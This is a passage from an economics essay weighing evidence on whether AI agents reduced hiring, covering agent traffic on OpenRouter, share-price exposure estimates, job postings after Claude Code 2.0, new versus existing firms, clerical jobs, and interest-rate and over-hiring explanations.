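Most of this evidence comes from years when people used AI mainly as a chatbot. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) measured the use of agents through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of AI models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. They counted use as agentic when a model's response ended by calling a tool, for example to query a database or run code. Agentic use rose from about 8% of OpenRouter's traffic in July 2025 to 64% in June 2026.

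They could not observe how much each company used agents, so they inferred its exposure from its share price. For each company they fitted this equation to 26 weeks of data:

Share return = *α* + *β* × growth in agent use + *m* × market return + error

The market term removes the part of a company's return that it shares with the stock market as a whole. *β* shows whether the remaining return tends to be higher or lower in weeks when agent use grows quickly. Health-care shares, for instance, had a negative average *β*, returning roughly half a percent less in a week when agent use grew about 36 percentage points faster.

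The researchers then compared each company's *β* with its later job advertisements, using 34.8 million postings from 1,784 listed companies. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with 2.1% lower growth in postings over the next six months and 3.2% lower growth over nine months.

Bad news about a company could lower both its share price and its hiring, so Borri and colleagues also studied postings before and after the September 2025 release of Claude Code 2.0, a much more capable version of Anthropic's coding agent. They measured *β* just before the release and found no clear relationship with postings in earlier months. After the release, one standard deviation more exposure was associated with 4.7% lower growth in postings over six months. When they also controlled for exposure to AI in general, the fall was about 4.5% for non-senior jobs and close to zero for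 senior ones.

These are relative changes. Over nine months, average postings rose by about 7% in the 25% of companies with the lowest exposure and fell by about 1% in the 25% with the highest. Postings are an imperfect measure of hiring, because employers also recruit through referrals and internal moves.

It is unclear what *β* measures. Investors may buy a company's shares because they expect agents to cut its wage bill, or because they expect it to sell more AI products. Companies with a higher *β* did mention AI agents more often in later financial filings, which suggests that it reflects something about agents. But if agents were replacing office work, we would expect a larger fall for office jobs than for jobs that software agents can hardly do. After the Claude Code release, the estimated fall was 2.7% for sales and office jobs and 2.8% for production and transport jobs. More exposed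 companies may have been cutting recruitment in general.

The task-based scores did not help to predict which postings would fall. The difference between jobs with high and low scores was small and inconsistent across three measures, including the 2023 score, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a difference of several percentage points. Other evidence on seniority also conflicts. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* describes a study of online vacancies in which postings fell in exposed occupations, but not significantly more for junior jobs than for senior ones.

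The payroll gap grew from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026, continuing the earlier trend. If agents had suddenly begun replacing young workers, the gap might have widened sharply as agent use spread. However, much of the traffic on OpenRouter comes from coding and other software tasks, so the rise in agent use there may not match what happened in ordinary offices.

### Losses at existing firms and gains at new ones

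Esposito and Zhang found no relationship between exposure to language models and job gains or losses at American workplaces through the first quarter of 2026. They used government records for 72 industries and separated workplaces that were already operating in late 2022 from those that opened later. The older workplaces lost jobs equal to 13.6% of 2019 employment, and the newer ones added more jobs than that. Such turnover is normal, and it was no faster than before.

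Exposure one standard deviation higher was associated with an extra loss of 1.1 percentage points at existing workplaces, with a margin of error of about 3.7 points. The true effect could therefore be zero or several times larger. A loss as small as the one among young workers in the ADP sample could easily go unnoticed in these records.

Esposito and Zhang studied new and existing firms separately because employment had changed differently in the two groups during the computing era. Firms that first hired employees in 1978 or later held 42% of American payroll jobs by 1998. To see whether automation contributed, they compared 84 industries by their exposure to it, measured by how closely each industry's 1980 mix of occupations matched automation patents from the 1980s. The table shows how employment changed with one standard deviation more exposure, as a percentage of the industry's 1978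 employment. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals calculated from the reported standard errors.

| | 1978 to 1982 | 1978 to 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms operating before 1977 | −5.0 (−8.6 to −1.3) | −9.4 (−22.3 to +3.5) |
| Firms that entered from 1977 | +0.8 (−1.7 to +3.3) | +5.9 (−8.1 to +20.0) |

The early loss at older firms is clear. The best estimate is that new firms had offset about 63% of it by 1998, but they may have offset none of it or more than all of it. The estimates became less precise over longer periods because industries had more time to diverge for reasons unrelated to automation. The pattern is also weak evidence about clerks, because when Esposito and Zhang instead ranked industries by their share of routine mental work, the measure closest to clerical tasks, they found no clear effect on older or new firms.

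Job statistics may record losses before gains even when both begin at the same time. When an insurer leaves a claims post vacant, its payroll shrinks that quarter. A founder who uses the same technology to start a company may work unpaid for a year and then use contractors, who also don't appear on a payroll. New kinds of jobs can also be counted under old titles until statisticians revise their categories.

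Esposito and Zhang estimated the size of this distortion with a simulation in which AI spreads over seven years. Actual paid hours in the simulation fall by at most 0.23% and recover after about seven years. If new work enters the statistics one to three years late on average, the measured fall is 0.6% to 1.0%, and the measured recovery takes eight to twelve years. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, and a fall this small would be hard to detect in national data. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that their null result is equally consistent with AI having no effect on employment.

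There are early signs of new business activity outside payrolls. In two studies, business formation rose by 10% to 20% in industries where AI can help with starting a business. In 2024 the number of American businesses without employees grew by 1.56 million, while private payrolls had a net gain of 0.89 million jobs. Many of those businesses are part-time, however, and the count does not show whether AI caused the increase. Even if these businesses later hire, they may not need clerks, whose number grew far more slowly than total employment after 1980.

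### Evidence on clerks

None of these studies estimates the effect of AI on clerical workers alone. The closest evidence is on customer service representatives. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports from the ADP data that employment of young representatives has fallen since late 2022, while employment of older ones has been stable or grown.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked separately at exposed jobs that people cannot easily do from home, such as bank teller, file clerk, bookkeeping clerk and receptionist. Young workers' employment again grew more slowly in the more exposed jobs in this group, so remote work and outsourcing probably do not explain the whole gap. In occupations with few graduates, which include many clerical jobs, the gap extended to workers as old as 30. Experience may therefore protect clerks less than it protects professionals.

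Job advertisements show a similar pattern. Esposito and Zhang cite a study of nearly all American postings from 2019 to March 2025, which found that postings for routine, easily automated jobs fell by 13% after ChatGPT appeared, while postings for analytical, technical and creative jobs rose by 20%.

The long decline in clerical work makes these figures hard to interpret. If the number of secretaries kept falling at its 2004–2024 rate, it would drop by almost 9% between November 2022 and June 2026 even without AI. If employers made this cut by hiring fewer people, most of it would fall on young workers, which is also the pattern in the payroll data. To attribute clerical job losses to AI, a study would have to show that the number of clerks fell faster than before, or that the decline shifted to jobs that earlier software had not affected.

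### Interest rates, over-hiring or AI

Economists at Google blamed rising interest rates when the payroll study first appeared, according to Fortune (2026). The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, and higher borrowing costs make companies less willing to expand. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) replies that the occupations most exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked.

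That reply is reasonable but incomplete. Its measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from rate changes before 2020 and does not distinguish young workers from old. Meng and Chen cite a Census Bureau study by Tucker, which found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12.4% in exposed industries and that monetary policy explained up to a quarter of the fall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also concede that the decline in their within-firm comparison became statistically clear only in 2024. Other causes probably explain part of the earlier decline.

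Young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, measured relative to the least exposed, rose 13 percentage points above its 2018–19 level by mid-2020 and was back to about that level by November 2022. If employers had only been correcting for over-hiring during the pandemic, the fall should have ended there, but relative employment fell by roughly another 17 points. Leaving out technology firms, which many people associate with over-hiring, made little difference.

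Knowing the volume of work would help to separate the three explanations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurer had 100 claims clerks in 2019, each handling 1,000 claims a year. By 2022 it had 120 clerks handling 110,000 claims, or 917 each. By 2026 it was back to 100 clerks because it had left vacancies unfilled.

| Main cause of the cut | Claims in 2026 | Claims per clerk |
|---|---|---|
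| Higher interest rates reduced business | 92,000 | 920 |
| The insurer reversed its over-hiring | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| AI took over some of the work | 130,000 | 1,300 |

The number of clerks and the way the insurer reduced it are the same in every row, but claims per clerk rise well above their earlier level only in the third. Other software or simpler claims could also cause that rise, so researchers would need to compare similar offices that adopted AI at different times, as Feigenbaum and Gross did with telephone exchanges. They would also need to know which posts became vacant, which ones the employer refilled, and whether AI had already taken over tasks in the posts left empty.

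Studies that compare employment by AI adoption have reached different results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers in AI-exposed jobs fell most in the states that use Claude most. Meng and Chen cite an American study in which firms that adopted generative AI slowed their junior hiring, but also Danish evidence that young workers' employment fell no more in workplaces that encouraged AI use than in other workplaces. They also cite a study in which companies that adopted GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, hired more entry-level software engineers. Companies choose whether to adopt AI, and their plans to expand or cut staff may affect that choice, so these comparisons isolate the effect of automation less well than a city's switch to dial telephones does.
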